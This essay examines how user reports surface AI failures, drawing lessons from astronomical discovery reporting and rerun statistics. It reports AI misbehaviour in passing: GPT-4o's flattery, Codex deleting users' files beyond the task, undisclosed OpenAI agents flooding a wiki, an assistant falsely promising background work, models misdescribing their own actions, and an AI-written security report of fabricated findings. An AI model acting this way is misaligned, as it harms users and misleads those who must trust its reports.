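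Two more bugs had appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The other sometimes caused the software that picks the next word to drop the most likely one. This bug depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and began investigating only late in the month. A rough calculation shows why. In the logs of Google's coding assistant that Nam and colleagues studied, about 7% of turns were negative in tone. If Claude's users were normally as dissatisfied, and every misrouted request disappointed someone, the first bug would have raised this share to only 7.7% initially, but to about 22% at its peak,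 which is hard to overlook. The real increases were presumably smaller, as many misrouted requests must have got acceptable answers.

The three bugs also overlapped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that this produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. Privacy rules restricted which conversations engineers could read, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. The company's tests didn't show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

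Anthropic corrected the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after it began, though the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. In *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the problem, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find and isolate the bugs. Users of Google's cloud service would have had little chance of helping, because the misrouting affected fewer than four in a million Sonnet 4 requests there, and their complaints alone could easily have been lost among ordinary ones.

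### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

The following spring, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three separate changes.

The first change was deliberate. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering in Claude Code, because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Internal tests had suggested that answers would be only slightly worse, but users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the old one.

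From 26 March, a bug made the program delete the model's old reasoning too often. The program was supposed to delete it once, to save time and money, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every turn from then on. The model kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so users saw it repeat itself and behave oddly. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

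On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep most final answers within 100 words and the text between actions within 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

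One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the model's requests to read a file, run a command and so on). She found that Claude had become more likely to change code without studying it first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms she described closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, although the company's account does not support every claim in her report. Her work resembles that of amateur astronomers who search survey data for what professionals have missed.

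She and other users had to overcome considerable doubt. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic later credited people who had used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. A company with angry customers has a reason to give them generous credit. Anthropic's admission that its own tests and staff use had not initially reproduced the problems is more convincing because it is embarrassing.

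Providers also have some reason to doubt user reports, since people complain that a model has got worse even when nobody can find a cause. In April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton responded to such complaints by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). That may well have been correct at the time, but it would not have answered the complaints of 2025 and 2026, when the faults were in the software around the model. Many users in those two years suspected that Anthropic was saving on computing power. If the company's explanation is true, the problems they noticed were real but mostly had other causes.

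### How rare these failures were

The table shows how long each fault lasted and how many people it could reach.

| Fault | Dates | Days until the fix | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 | Apparently everyone using the default model |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August–2 September 2025 | 8 | Some requests to three models |
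| Likeliest word dropped | 25 August–4 September 2025 for one model, longer for another | 10 or more | Some requests to one model, probably also to two others |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 | Everyone who kept the default |
| Old reasoning deleted | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 | Sessions resumed after an hour's break |
| Limit on answer length | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 | Claude Code users on three models |

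Even the smallest percentage in the table, 0.8%, is 1,600 times the one-in-200,000 rate below which OpenAI's simulated deployments stop being useful. A tester who sent 500 requests through the affected system would have had a 98% chance of encountering the misrouting at least once. The companies' tests missed these faults because they measured something else, ran on a different set-up or were not sensitive enough. The cases are good evidence that users notice things that tests do not measure, but they provide little evidence about whether users can find failures too rare for tests to catch.

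A somewhat rarer failure occurred in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex had become worse, and OpenAI assigned a team to investigate. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that the team found no single large cause, but did find a subtle bug in the code that constrains the model's output. The team later matched this bug to reports of answers that changed language mid-sentence. In the published example, an English explanation of some code continues in Korean. OpenAI thinks the bug affected fewer than one in 400 sessions.

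That is still about 500 times the one-in-200,000 rate, and users get only part of the credit for finding the bug. They had reported the symptom, but the engineers found the bug while investigating a much broader complaint, which they largely could not confirm. By then the engineers were also receiving much better reports, through an improved feedback command that let them trace a problematic conversation to the hardware it had run on.

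The best candidate for a rare, serious failure that users brought to light followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer posted that the model had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to an article included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), the post had 4.5 million views. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Ticong (2026) counted three developers with separate accounts of lost data, one of whom said the damage began after the requested task was finished.

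By 16 July, OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and had an explanation, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026). Most often, the user had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can touch. The model then tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and mistakenly deleted the personal folder itself.

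A handful of reports does not show how rare the failure was. Five reports would imply about 1,000 deletions if half of those affected noticed and 1% of those who noticed reported it, as in the previous section's example. But people who have lost all their files are much more likely to report it. If everyone noticed and half of them reported it, five reports would imply only ten deletions.

Shumer may not have been the first to see this kind of failure, either. On 7 March, a user in Australion described a similar loss on OpenAI's developer forum, in a post copied as *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026). That user was running GPT-5.4, also with full access, and lost files from the desktop and several project folders. The user called it "another confirmed case", which implies at least one earlier case. The model was different, and the cause may have been too. If the cause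 was the same, the failure had been reported publicly four months before Shumer's report, which millions saw.

### What users did not report

The most serious harm connected with ChatGPT's flattery took much longer to become known than the flattery itself. In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call this one of the first signs of trouble. The senders were delighted and weren't complaining, so someone at OpenAI had to recognize their enthusiasm as evidence of a problem.

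OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of mental distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. In August, after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

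Also after August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This figure gives an idea of how many people were at risk and poorly placed to report a failure, but it is not a count of failures, because many of them may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Relatives, journalists and lawyers spoke for some of these people, usually after the harm was done.

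Some AI failures have no user to notice them. In September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents appear to have been the company's own and not part of a public product. Most of the evidence was in deleted pages, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, then reported six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026).

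Users may miss more failures as they hand over longer tasks. In the discussion of Claude Code that InfoQ summarizes, one user remarked that a drop in quality is obvious when you work with the program yourself, but stays hidden in an automated series of tasks until something breaks several steps later. By then the user may no longer know which step failed, let alone which version of the model was responsible.

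Many failures that users notice are never reported. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI models to search ChatGPT conversations for moments when the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours. Some users described the problem in the conversation, while others only sounded annoyed. In a few cases, the user apparently could not have noticed the fault.

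### Which failures spread online

The GPT-4o update had every trait that Dai and colleagues say helps a failure spread on social media. Everyone had the update, so anyone could produce an example within minutes, and the examples were funny or alarming. Some users made up scenarios to see how far the model's flattery would go.

The previous section's formula for rare failures also applies to posts about failures, if the failure rate is replaced by the chance that a post spreads widely. If one in 10,000 posts about a funny failure spreads, 10,000 posts give a 63% chance that at least one does, and three posts give a 0.03% chance. If the failure is dull and only one post in a million spreads, 10,000 posts give a 1% chance and three give almost none. These numbers are invented, and posts are not really independent, since one popular example encourages people to look for more. That effect widens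 the gap between failures with many posts and those with few, because it mainly helps failures that anyone can reproduce.

Whether a failure is caught can depend on whether it is amusing, as when OpenAI's models began overusing the word "goblin". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone. While OpenAI was checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in its answers asked the team to count those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word had risen by 175%. The company wasn't alarmed until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more goblins. It then traced the habit to a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of the mentions of goblins.

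A single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless, and no user could have measured the increase in mentions from their own conversations. People noticed it because goblins are strange and memorable. If the same kind of training accident had made the model slightly too confident about drug interactions, each answer would have looked normal and nobody would have shared it as a joke.

Researchers, engineers, programmers or technology entrepreneurs started the audit in nine of the 15 cases that Shen and colleagues list. In the Apple Card case, for example, a technology entrepreneur noticed that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. VentureBeat reported that critics of the flattering GPT-4o included Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI. Such people may be better at recognizing failures, as skilled amateurs are at recognizing comets. They also have more followers, which may be why their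 complaints were noticed. These cases alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The companies' own accounts have the same selection bias. Providers tend to publish a detailed explanation after a public outcry, but would rarely publish one after ignoring a report or quietly fixing a failure. It is therefore impossible to work out from these accounts how often users' reports succeed.

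Dull failures do occasionally become public if someone measures them. On 14 June 2026, a user of GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, reported that Codex was writing unusually large amounts of data to disk, which can wear out a computer's storage. Windows Report's *OpenAI Codex CLI Bug May Wear Out SSDs With Excessive Logging* says that similar reports seem to go back to April. Codex was continuously recording diagnostic information in a single file, so anyone who had the program could check whether the file on their own computer was growing.

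## Collecting reports that another person can check

Anyone who had Codex could check the complaint about disk writes by looking at one file. Most AI failures don't leave evidence that is so easy to check, so whether a second person can verify one depends largely on what the first person wrote down. Astronomers agreed long ago on what a discoverer has to record, and they reject reports that lack it.

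### What astronomers ask for

For every report of a new comet that is real, perhaps five are mistaken, according to the Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams' *So You Think You've Discovered A Comet*. Most people who make mistaken reports have seen the object only once, without any sign that it moves, or have relied on a single photograph.

The bureau therefore wants observers to go through a checklist first, with much the same steps as the IAU's guide: make sure the image is real, look for motion and look up the known objects. Ghost images can fool even professionals, and many would-be discoverers report a galaxy or a tight group of stars because they lack an atlas good enough to show it.

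Someone who is still convinced of a discovery can then write the report. An observer searching by eye should give the position to within about a thirtieth of the Moon's width and the time to within a minute and a half. One with a digital camera should measure the position hundreds of times more precisely, in every image. The report should also list the observing site, the instrument, the exposure times and the catalogues the observer has checked. CBAT recommends a confirming observation on a second night. The Australian William Bradfield always made one before reporting, and all 18 of his comets bear his name alone.

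For supernovae, CBAT also asks for details of earlier images in which the object does not appear, including how faint an object each image could have shown. The object's absence means little if the image could not have shown a supernova that faint. According to its *Information You Should Include In A Discovery Report*, the bureau does not act on reports that lack the necessary information.

CBAT does not want observers to send images unless it asks for them, because it has too few staff to analyse them. It can manage without them because an observer can reduce an image to a position, a few numbers that others can check with their own telescopes. A conversation can't be reduced in this way, so if a user reports that a chatbot "gave dangerous advice", a checker needs to see the advice and what led up to it.

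The Minor Planet Center's *Reporting Observations* asks for at least three positions per object per night if possible, and the Center generally returns a whole batch if any object in it has only one position. Observers should also measure the well-known objects in their images, because if those positions are right, the position of the unknown object is probably right too. The most common mistake is a wrong time, which is also one of the hardest to correct after publication.

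### The Sungrazer Project

Volunteers in the Sungrazer Project need no telescope, because they search for comets in images from SOHO, a European and American spacecraft that has watched the Sun since the 1990s. Two of its cameras, C2 and C3, block out the Sun's disc, revealing small comets too close to the Sun to be seen from Earth. SOHO's scientists put the images online almost immediately. Amateurs began emailing the scientists about comets in the images, so on 2 November 2000 the scientists opened a web page for reports, according to the Sungrazer Project's *SOHO-5000!*.

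Volunteers had found 95% of SOHO's comets as of September 2015, according to NASA's *SOHO's 3000th Comet*. Hamisevicz (2024), in *NRL's Sungrazer Project Discovers 5000th Comet*, reports that the project reached its 5,000th comet on 25 March 2024. The project's *July-August 2025 Confirmations* reports that the count had risen to 5,217 by late July 2025, and that by the end of August volunteers had found another 101 comets with CCOR-1, a newer camera on a weather satellite.

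A report to the Sungrazer Project includes the date, the camera, the image size and the corner from which the volunteer measured, followed by the time and the x and y coordinates for each image. The project requires at least two positions from C2 or three from C3. It almost always disregards a report with only one position, and another volunteer may add a second and take the credit.

To be confirmed, a comet must be visible in at least five consecutive images, although the project's step-by-step instructions say six or seven. The images are usually 12 minutes apart, so five of them cover 48 minutes. A volunteer can file a claim after the second C2 image and add the remaining positions later, but has to retract it if they can't find at least five in total.

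Comet hunters routinely retract claims. The Sungrazer Project's public log for 17 to 25 November 2025 lists 21 possible comets and seven retractions. Three regular comet hunters made all seven retractions, most within a few hours of the original claim.

Volunteers can also endorse one another's reports, but only if they have seen the object in the images and verified the measurements. An endorsement doesn't give a report priority, and the project asks beginners not to endorse anything, because careless endorsements make real comets harder to confirm. Users who click "this happened to me too" under a post about a chatbot have usually done much less checking.

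Sometimes the numbers in the log give a reader reason to doubt a report without knowing who sent it. In one report from 18 November, the object moves six to eight pixels to the left every 12 minutes over the first five images. In another from the same day, the supposed comet hardly moves for three images and then jumps 17 pixels sideways, which comets don't do.

Small omissions and errors can delay confirmation of a real discovery for months. In December 2024, a Sungrazer Project volunteer reported a comet but dated the images 8 December instead of 7 December. Karl Battams, who runs the project and checks the claims, did not confirm the comet until the project's *April and May 2025 Confirmations*, after another volunteer had repeatedly reminded him to look again.

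The coordinates in the first reports from CCOR-1 did not match Battams's because the volunteers had measured positions on oddly shaped processed images, while he was using the full-size originals. In the Sungrazer Project's confirmations for February 2025, he listed four reports he could not confirm and added that he might have been looking in the wrong place. Someone who tests a chatbot failure in a different app from the user's may make the same kind of mistake.

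*Coronagraph Comets 2026* (Shanklin, 2026), a list of comets discovered in coronagraph images, uses one code for reports that nobody confirmed and another for confirmed comets with too few observations. People who collect AI failures could make the same distinction. Otherwise, real but poorly documented failures are grouped with mistaken reports, and nobody looks for them again.

### Existing forms for AI failures

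*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Most belong to AI companies, security organizations or public databases. The longest form, from the research organization MITRE, had 53 fields, and the shortest, OpenAI's form for security researchers, had seven. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

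A form with more fields does not necessarily collect more kinds of information. By the study's count, OpenAI's seven-field form covered 11 kinds, while the AI Incident Database's 19-field form covered nine.

The most serious gap in the reporting forms is information about the AI system. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Most forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the rest to free text. But "Claude" can mean any of several models and versions, with or without extended reasoning, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product.

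Anthropic's misrouting bug of August 2025 shows how much the route can matter, since it affected almost no requests on Google's cloud service. If every report had given the route as well as the model's name, engineers could have seen that hardly any of the complaints came from Google's service.

Longpre and colleagues then built a form of their own, also called FLARE-AI. It develops an idea from Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which called for standardized flaw reports. The reporter begins with three yes-or-no questions:

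- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material showing children, whether real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which further questions appear, so the form has between 17 and 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The third question asks about material that can be a crime to possess or send, even as evidence. If the reporter answers yes, the normal process stops and they get directions to the appropriate authorities instead. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave reporters any guidance about this legal risk.

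FLARE-AI was a demonstration when it opened on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the software could prepare a report for many recipients, but only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it. One working connection is to the CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review the reports and contact the affected companies if necessary. The system's status does not seem to have changed since July.

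### A model report

The table shows what a good report might contain. The example is the cooking assistant from the first section, which suggests a peanut sauce to a family with a peanut allergy. All the details are invented.

| Field | Why a checker needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The cause may lie far back in the conversation | All 42 messages attached. The user mentions a daughter's peanut allergy in message 3 and asks for a noodle sauce in message 41. The assistant suggests one with peanut butter in message 42. |
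| Time | The provider can find the logs and see which software was running | 14 November 2026, 18:52 Universal Time |
| Version and access route | The same model can behave differently in different products | Supermarket's iPhone app, version 8.3. Underlying model unknown. |
| Settings | They can change the answer | English, "quick answers" switched on |
| Memory and tools | Information may have come from outside the conversation | Memory of earlier conversations switched off. The assistant searched a recipe collection before answering. |
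| Number of attempts | A single harmless rerun proves little | Ten new answers to message 41. Two contained peanuts. |
| Expected behaviour | The checker can judge whether this is a failure at all | No peanuts. The app's help page promises that the assistant respects allergies the user mentions. |
| Checks already made | The checker can rule out other explanations | In ten short new conversations that mentioned the allergy, no recipe contained peanuts. When the user went back and replaced message 41 with "Which foods do we avoid?", the assistant answered "peanuts". |

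The transcript is the most valuable part of the report. If the chance of a peanut recipe at message 42 is one in five, a checker who starts from the attached conversation and generates the reply ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. A checker with only a summary would probably write a short conversation about noodles and allergies, as the user did in the first check, and see nothing wrong.

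The user's record of the eight harmless answers also matters, and serves the same purpose as earlier images in which a supernova does not appear. Without it, a checker whose first rerun was harmless might dismiss the report.

The user already knew the right answer to the question about foods to avoid, so the question served as a check, like the known asteroids in an astronomer's image. The assistant's correct answer shows that it could still retrieve the allergy at that point in the conversation. If its memory of earlier conversations had been on, the answer might have come from there and would have been much weaker evidence of this.

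The recipe search suggests that the assistant may instead have copied a recipe without checking its ingredients against the allergy. The user doesn't need to decide whether it did. Some of the academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted objected to a field for the causes of a flaw, such as the training data, because outsiders often can't know them. An optional guess does no harm if the form separates it from what the user observed.

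When repeating a failure could do more damage, as when a coding assistant has deleted a folder, the user should not try ten more times to see whether it happens again. The report instead needs the exact commands the assistant ran and the permissions it had. For the file deletions of July 2026, the crucial setting was usually full access to the computer without a sandbox.

### Short forms and usable detail

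Few people annoyed with a recipe app will fill in a long report form. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that too many compulsory fields would discourage reports, while the companies that receive them wanted more detail.

The number of reports that someone can actually check is

people who start × share who finish × share of finished reports with enough detail

A long form can produce more usable reports than a short one, even if fewer people finish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people open a form. If it is short, 500 finish it, but only 5% of their reports contain enough detail, which leaves 25. If it is long, only 100 finish it, but 40% of their reports are detailed enough, which leaves 40, and staff have 400 fewer reports to read. But if the long form is so tedious that only 20 people finish it, it produces eight usable reports, and the short form is better.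 Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how their form affects reporting rates.

A long form also changes who reports. People who know what a model version is are more likely to finish it, and they already reported most of the well-known cases in the previous section. A failure that mainly affects people with little technical knowledge could go entirely unreported.

Much of the conflict would go away if users didn't have to supply the technical details. The provider already has the first five items in the table, and a report button could attach them with the user's permission. The user would then only have to explain what was wrong and describe any further attempts or checks. OpenAI's improved feedback command for Codex did something similar by letting engineers trace a conversation to the hardware it had run on. In the example, the supermarket would know which model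 its app was using even though the customer did not.

This works less well for reports to anyone other than the provider. A conversation number is useless to an independent clearinghouse that cannot open the provider's logs. Users would need a button that exports the conversation with its version, settings and tool records to a file they can share. Few would otherwise think to record the settings before an update changed them.

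Reporters can add the rest of the detail later. Sungrazer volunteers file two or three positions first and add more as new images arrive. An AI clearinghouse could likewise accept a one-line complaint with an attached transcript, and ask the reporter for further attempts only if the complaint looked serious or resembled others. It couldn't do this if the report was anonymous and it had no way to reach the reporter. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional but encourages people to give them.

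### The privacy of transcripts

A photograph of the night sky reveals nothing about the photographer except perhaps their location. But a conversation of forty messages with a cooking assistant may contain a child's name, her medical history and the dates her family will be away. A transcript from a coding assistant may contain an employer's unpublished code, which the user has no right to share.

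FLARE-AI is designed to let reporters create and download a report without the server storing it. If they decide to send it, software scans the free text for personal information and replaces the reporter's identity with a code that is meant to be irreversible. Incident databases receive only the public part of the report, while developers receive the full technical details. The scan will probably catch a telephone number more easily than a story whose details identify a particular family.

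Users can also remove private passages themselves, but they may accidentally remove the cause of the failure. Suppose the assistant overlooks the allergy only when the conversation is long, and the user deletes 20 messages about a divorce before sharing it. The failure may never recur in the shortened version. Anyone who shortens a transcript should rerun it several times. If the failure still occurs, other people can use that version without seeing what was removed. If it doesn't, the original may have to stay with the provider, and an outside checker can't do much.

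Even with perfect redaction, a collection of shared transcripts would be biased, because people are more willing to share some conversations than others. It would probably contain plenty of code and recipes but few conversations about a marriage or a delusion. The worst harm connected with ChatGPT's flattery happened in personal conversations like these, and often the user did not think anything was wrong.

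### The model's explanation of itself

Many users will ask the assistant why it made the mistake and paste its reply into the report. Suppose the cooking assistant says that the beginning of the conversation, 40 turns back, had dropped out of its memory. This explanation is plausible but wrong, because the assistant named peanuts when the user replaced message 41 with a question about foods to avoid.

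The apology is weak evidence because the chatbot generates it from the text of the conversation, which now includes the complaint. The model has little or no access to the calculations behind its earlier answer, so it may write whatever explanation best fits the text. A question such as "Did you forget because this chat is so long?" can also steer the model toward saying yes, especially if it tends to agree with people.

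Models also misdescribe what they are doing while they do it. GPT-5.1, for example, presented calculations as searches. A log of the tools a model used is much better evidence than the model's own account.

Letting a chatbot write the report carries a similar danger. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines an AI-written report of a security flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The function it named did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session offered as proof was made up. Stenberg adds that the share of such reports has since become low. But a chatbot that writes up a user's rough notes could still add a version number or a second attempt that was not in them, and a checker would have no reason to doubt it.

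A model's explanation can still suggest what to test. If the explanation is the length of the conversation, someone can cut half of the irrelevant messages and see whether peanuts appear less often. If it is the recipe search, they can switch the search off and ask for the sauce again.

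## Confirming a failure that does not happen every time

Even a complete report of an AI failure describes something that happened once. Somebody else usually has to see the failure too before anyone spends time on a fix. Astronomers can calculate where a moving object will be next and ask others to look there, but someone checking an AI failure can only try again and count how often it recurs.

### How strangers confirm a near-Earth asteroid

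The first images of a possible near-Earth asteroid usually come from one telescope and cover an hour or so, and many different orbits fit such a short track. Vereš, Payne and colleagues (2018), in *Unconfirmed Near-Earth Objects*, explain how the Minor Planet Center decides which objects should be observed again. A program called digest2 compares the possible orbits with the known population of asteroids and gives the object a score from 0 to 100. Objects that score 65 or more go on the NEO Confirmation Page. About 93% of the objects that scored 100 turned out to be near-Earth asteroids, but only 37% of those that scored 95 did, so the score can't be read as a percentage chance.

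At first the possible orbits all put the object in nearly the same place, so observers know which small patch of sky to search. If someone on another continent finds a dot there, moving at the predicted speed, a camera fault at the first telescope can't explain it. The second observer doesn't have to know or trust the first. Each new position also rules out some of the orbits, which makes the next prediction more precise.

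The Minor Planet Center lets a program assign a designation only if the object meets 16 conditions. The main ones are:

- There are at least ten observations, and they span at least a day.
- They come from at least two observatories, in at least three separate submissions.
- The orbit calculation uses more than 85% of them.
- The residuals, which are the differences between the measured and calculated positions, show no suspicious pattern.

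These conditions catch different mistakes. Ten positions from one telescope could all be wrong because its clock is wrong, and a second observatory would reveal that. If somebody has mixed up two asteroids, the residuals will probably look odd. The program leaves the staff to handle suspected comets and anything that might hit the Earth. The Minor Planet Center describes its automation as "deliberately conservative". From the start of 2025 to 29 December, 6,331 objects appeared on the page and 5,013 received designations as new objects.

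People can check the orbit calculations as well as the observations. NEOfixer, a service at the University of Arizona, computes its own orbits from the public measurements, using different software. It also tracks which objects other stations intend to observe.

An unconfirmed object can come off the page automatically after five days if its observations span less than 20 hours and nobody has reported a comet's haze. It must also be too faint or too close to the Sun, have been listed for 20 days, or have too uncertain a predicted position. For the brightest objects, the uncertainty limit is 30 degrees, about sixty times the width of the full Moon.

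The Minor Planet Center keeps the measurements of dropped objects in its Isolated Tracklet File, which held 9.5 million observations at the end of 2025. That year it accepted 58,116 links, each joining entries in the file that together formed a new object. One contributor, A. Doppler, found 31,708 of them. Observers can therefore help by reporting an object even if they saw it on only one night, as the Center's *Discoveries, Credit and Naming* advises.

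Failure to confirm an object is weak evidence that it isn't real. Vereš and colleagues examined 17,030 candidates posted between 2013 and 2016, of which 1,909 initially went unconfirmed. Later matches identified 315 of these. The other 1,594 stayed unconfirmed mainly because almost nobody had observed them again; only 17 had received any follow-up observations. The researchers estimate that about 926 were real near-Earth asteroids. They assumed that unconfirmed objects were as likely to be real as confirmed ones with the same score, so the estimate is too high if many were camera faults.

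Speed made a large difference. Among candidates with the top score, about 10% went unconfirmed when they were reported within three hours, and about 20% when reporting took ten. The survey with the Dark Energy Camera in Chile had no telescope of its own for follow-up and lost 59% of its candidates, while the Mount Lemmon survey in Arizona had one and lost 6%. The Chilean camera also found fainter objects, which are harder to see again. A chatbot user who regenerates an answer right away has a similar advantage, because the conversation, the settings and usually the software are still the same.

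*NEO Confirmation Page Objects in 2026* (2026), a running list of outcomes, separates objects that were "not confirmed" from those that do "not exist". Even the second label isn't always final. The list applied it to object LVZ0026 on 6 November, but four days later it turned out to be the same as another object on the page, which was not an asteroid and was probably an artificial satellite.

### How many reruns are enough

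If someone runs the same input repeatedly on the same version with the same settings, an AI failure should happen in some share q of the runs. As with rare failures among users, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/q.

| Failure rate per run (q) | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that ten runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 0.1% |
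| 1 in 5 | 14 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 35% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99% |

By the same rule, if n runs produce no failure, a checker can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean runs therefore show that the rate is probably below 1%, but they don't refute a user's report of a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

A failure that is rare among users may still be common when a reported conversation is rerun, because q is the failure rate for that one conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million ordinary conversations each have a one-in-a-million chance of a failure, and ten unusual ones each have a 50% chance. On average this produces six failures, five of them in the unusual conversations. If users are equally likely to report any of the six, a given report has an 83% chance of coming from a conversation that fails half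 the time.

The checker can also use this to decide when to stop. After five reruns without the failure, the chance that the report comes from an unusual conversation has dropped to about 14%, and after ten to 0.5%. By then the report almost certainly comes from an ordinary conversation, where reproducing the failure would take about three million reruns, so the checker should try something else. Real failures don't divide so neatly into two groups, but Jones and colleagues found that a few prompts account for most of the risk, so a short series of reruns is usually worth trying.

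Finding out what triggers a failure takes more runs than showing that it exists. In the cooking assistant example, two of ten new answers in the long conversation contained peanuts, while none of the ten short conversations did. This is weak evidence that the length of the conversation caused the failures, because if two failures fell at random among twenty runs, both would land in the long conversation 24% of the time. With eight failures in forty long runs and none in forty short ones, the corresponding chance is 0.3%.

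### When the failure does not come back

Providers can turn off the randomness in a chatbot's word choice so that it always picks the most likely word, but its answers may still vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, with the randomness off, gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two possible next words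 are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

A provider can avoid this with software that always adds numbers in the same order, though it runs somewhat slower. Otherwise, a failure that depends on such a close choice may appear at a busy hour and not at a quiet one, and a user cannot tell how busy the server was.

The software may also have changed since the report. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of online services often can't see which version they are using, and that a failure may stop happening after a fix. The old version may no longer exist when a researcher asks for it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) warns that repeating its requests would produce different responses, possibly because the provider has withdrawn the versions it used. Anyone can still verify the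 saved responses, and a check of 1,280 file fingerprints from one stage of the study found no mismatches.

The assistant's response can also depend on information saved from an earlier conversation, or on a web page that has since changed. Two people with the same app may be using different models if the company is testing a new one on some users.

The 3/n rule assumes that every run has the same chance of failing as the user's did. If that assumption is wrong, a hundred clean runs are little evidence against the user's report. For example, the Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning affected only sessions resumed after a long break, so a tester who kept opening new ones would never have seen it, even in 3,000 attempts. Anthropic says its engineers had trouble reproducing the bug partly because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even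 when staff tested the version customers had.

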